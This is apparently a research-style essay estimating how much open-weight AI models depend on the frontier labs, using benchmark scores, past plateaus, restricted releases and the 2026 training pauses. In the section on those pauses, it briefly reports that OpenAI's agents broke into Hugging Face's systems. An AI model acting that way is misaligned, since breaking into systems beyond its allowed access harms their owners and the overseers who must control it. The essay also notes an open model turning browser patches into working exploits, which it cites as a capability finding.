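Six months after a halt, open models would be about one point above the old frontier if dependence is low, level with it if dependence is high, and one point below it if dependence is total. We couldn't tell these cases apart, because the scores are too imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, for example, with a 90% confidence interval about 5 points wide. After a year, open models would be 6 points above the old frontier, 2 points above it, and level with it in the same three cases, and we could begin to distinguish them. So all the leaders would have to halt for about a year before we could learn much from open models' scores.

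The lag in months would also be misleading during a halt, so the gap in points is a better guide to what happens when the frontier slows. With total dependence, the gap would shrink from 5 points to about 1 in the first six months, but the lag would grow from 4 months to almost 7, because the date when the frontier was last at the open models' level would be further in the past. The same thing happens on a smaller scale between releases. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed.

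### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats the independent rate as fixed, but a slowdown could change it. It might rise if the leaders gave up chips that followers could rent, or fall if investors lost interest in AI. In the high-dependence setting, raising the independent rate *a* from 5 to 7 after a halt would put open models 11 points above the old frontier after two years, while lowering it to 3 would put them 4 points above. How investors and chip suppliers react could matter nearly as much as how much followers copy.

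The assumed gap of 5 points may also be too small. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. If we use 8 points and reduce the catch-up rates to match, open models take longer to catch up after a halt, about 8 months with low dependence and 11 with high dependence. But after two years they are still 14, 6 and 0 points above the old frontier, so the larger gap makes very little difference to the level they reach.

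The assumption that the pull keeps growing with the gap is more doubtful, because a follower needs computing power to use what it learns. If the assumption held, leaders who sped up to 30 points a year would eventually bring open models up to the same pace, however few chips the followers had. The pull probably has a ceiling instead, and if the leaders were already close to it, they could slow down somewhat without slowing open models.

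The catch-up rate also varies. SemiAnalysis ran its own benchmarks and found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the start of the AI agent period. Followers may have become better at copying (a higher *b* in the model) or at their own research (a higher *a*). Either change would help them catch up faster, but the two have opposite implications for a slowdown.

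Epoch AI derives ECI points from the pattern of benchmark scores, so going from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as going from 150 to 160. "Half the pace" here means that ECI scores rise half as fast.

#### Holding models back instead of stopping

In the model, the pull on followers comes from the models they can see and use. If leaders held back every new model for six months longer than they do now but kept working, the visible frontier would freeze for six months and then advance at its old speed. In all three settings, open models would eventually be six months, or 7.5 points, behind where they would otherwise have been. This gap would open faster with greater dependence. A year after releases resumed, open models would be more than 7 points lower with total dependence and about 5 points lower with low dependence.

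This result holds only if open developers working independently keep progressing more slowly than the frontier, and if frontier staff leak nothing when they change jobs or talk to friends.

The gap between the leaders' private models and the best open ones would grow, but people outside the companies might see it shrink if the leaders held back their best models. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their most capable models, given the legal uncertainty about releasing them.

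#### What a delay is worth

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If open models had reached this level a year later, browser makers could have used the year to find ways to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Otherwise, the same attacks would have come a year later and done about as much harm.

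For dangers of this kind, even the 0.9-year delay in the low-dependence setting could help, because software companies can change how they deliver fixes in that time. A one-year delay helps little when a defence takes a decade to build or no good defence exists. The case for slowing down then depends much more on whether open developers would fail to reach some capability levels for a very long time.

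### When the frontier stood still after GPT-4

The frontier came closest to halting after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, far longer than any model since. On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose only from 126.2 to 130.0 between March 2023 and June 2024.

The top score among open models rose from 109.7 points in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA-65B, to 129.0 in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1-405B. The gap to the frontier shrank from about 16 points to 1. Open developers could evidently make progress without the frontier advancing, at least while they were well behind it.

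That doesn't show which setting is right, because open models catch up with a barely moving frontier under all three. If the model starts with a gap of 16 points and the frontier rises by 3 points a year, open models should have been 1 point behind by July 2024 with total dependence and 1 or 2 points ahead with low dependence. They were 1 point behind, which fits total dependence slightly better. But the confidence interval for Llama 3.1-405B runs from about 125 to 131, and the low-dependence prediction is only just above it, so the difference is too small to decide between the two settings.

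Open models' actual progress fits the model badly. Under the model, they should have been gaining at least 26 points a year when GPT-4 was 16 points ahead. But between July 2023 and April 2024, the best open score rose only from 116.8 to 118.0, although GPT-4 was at least 8 points ahead the whole time. It then jumped by 11 points between April and July. A visible lead seems to have done little for open models until developers such as Meta had trained larger or better base models. This supports the view that computing power determines how fast open models improve, and it suggests that there is a limit to how much a lead can speed them up.

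The episode also differs from a real halt because frontier research continued, though its results weren't public yet. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter, while it worked on reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama 3.1-405B. If OpenAI had waited another year, we might know whether open models could pass a stationary frontier or would have stalled just below it.

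The following months give the dependence view some support. The best open score stayed at about 129 from July until December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 had raised it to 139.7 by 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview had shown what reasoning models could do. The five months without progress may mean that open developers had run out of things to copy, but a large developer might also take about that long between major models.

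### When the frontier sped up in 2024

Epoch AI finds that the frontier's pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The three settings predict different lags for the slower period, assuming that *a* and *b* didn't change:

| | Lag at 8 points a year | Lag at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | none, open models overtake | 4 months |
| High dependence | about 2 months | 4 months |
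| Total dependence | 4 months | 4 months |

Epoch AI's averages don't show whether the lag stayed the same after the speed-up, which would look like strong evidence for total dependence. The average lag was 3 months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, and 4 months and 8 points for early 2026. But the earlier period includes 18 months from after the speed-up, so it isn't a true "before" figure. Its average also hides large swings, such as the fall from 16 points in March 2023 to 1 in July 2024.

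Even a truly constant lag could have arisen because leaders and followers both sped up for the same reason. In the model, the lag in years is (1 − *a*/*g*) / *b*, so it stays the same if *a* and *g* rise in proportion. For instance, with a catch-up rate of 2, the lag is four months whether the frontier moves at 8 points a year and the independent rate is 2.7, or the frontier moves at 15 and the independent rate is 5.

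Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for the common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was two separate straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the models before them. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

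Open developers could also use reinforcement learning, so it would have raised their independent rate of progress as well as the leaders' pace. They may not have tried it on a large scale without the example of o1. But once they had learned the method, they would have kept it even if the leaders had stopped.

Epoch AI's scores also suggest that open models didn't speed up in 2024. They gained about 14 points a year between LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1-405B, and about the same from then until Kimi K3 in July 2026. Over roughly the same periods, the frontier's pace rose from 3 points a year to about 16. One explanation is that the leaders drove open models' progress throughout, first with GPT-4's large lead and then with a stream of new models. Another is that open developers advanced at their own speed, with little influence from the leaders.

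The second explanation fits the end points well. If open models had improved by 14 points a year with no pull from the frontier, the gap would have grown from 1 point in July 2024 to about 6 two years later, close to the actual gap of 5. In that case, halting the leaders in 2024 would have made no difference to open models. This is weak evidence, because the early scores are very uncertain. The confidence interval for LLaMA-65B runs from 102 to 114, so the pace in the first period could have been from about 11 to 19 points a year. But the fit does show that the record since 2023 is compatible with almost any degree of dependence on the frontier.

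### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners on 7 April 2026. It released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. For those nine weeks, open developers knew the more capable model existed but couldn't easily collect its outputs. If collecting outputs helps them more than knowing such a model is possible, open models should have fallen further behind.

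Restricting Mythos Preview kept less from followers than it seems. scaling01 estimates that the model was about one ECI point better than Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Epoch AI scores it less than a point below Fable 5. So 16 days into the restriction, followers could use a public model that was nearly as good as Mythos Preview overall, though perhaps not in the cyber skills for which Mythos Preview was best known.

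If open models' progress depended entirely on the frontier, each point of visible lead would add three points a year to their pace. Hiding Mythos Preview reduced the visible lead by about 5 points for 16 days and about 2 points for the following 47 days. That would have lowered open models' scores by at most a little over one point, which is too little for any benchmark index to detect.

The scores did not show a slowdown either. The best open score rose by only about 1 point between 7 April and mid-June, from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, but by 5 points when K3 came out in July. Developers would have begun work on all these models before or soon after the restriction started, so any effect would have shown up later, when Fable 5 was already available.

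The gap users saw did widen in June, but that was because the frontier jumped, an effect of ending the restriction rather than of imposing it. By the count in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, yet it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index while Fable 5 scored 60.

Long waits before release aren't new either. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis supposes, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Followers have therefore been learning from models some months older than the best ones inside the companies, and the measured lag already includes this delay.

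### The leaders' pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for its coming releases for two weeks, as it announced in August. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. These were the first deliberate slowdowns at the frontier, so they might seem to test whether a slower frontier lowers the level open models reach or delays it.

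The pauses were far too short. In the model, if all the leaders paused for two weeks and then resumed at the same speed, open models would eventually fall two weeks behind where they would otherwise have been. That delay equals 0.6 points, about a ninth of the width of K3's confidence interval. The September pause may have lasted longer, but OpenAI was releasing models again by late November, when Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

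The leaders also did not all pause at once. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, and followers could learn from it. Several companies are usually close to the top. According to The Decoder, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. If one leader pauses, another is likely to release something better before the pause affects followers.

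Research at OpenAI doesn't seem to have slowed much either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some effort had moved to safety, where documented working time rose 77% between January and September. That shift may slow capability growth more than a two-week pause does, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

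Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes two other changes at the time, tighter US rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation, that would slow Chinese developers whatever the leaders did. If open models fell further behind that autumn, we couldn't attribute that to the pauses, which should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

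Open models may not have fallen further behind. On the index Raschka uses, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The smaller gap could mean that Moonshot gained on the leaders during the pauses, or just that it published K3.1 Pro sooner after a leader's release. A month later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337.

American open developers would make a useful comparison, because the new rules on chip rental don't restrict them. If the pauses had helped followers, American open models should have gained on the frontier while the chip shortage held back Chinese ones. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and it ranked as the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind the frontier. But to tell whether American developers had gained ground, we would need a similar model from before the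 summer. The nearest candidate, Thinking Machines' Inkling, was released in mid-July, and its developer wasn't trying to match the leaders' scores.
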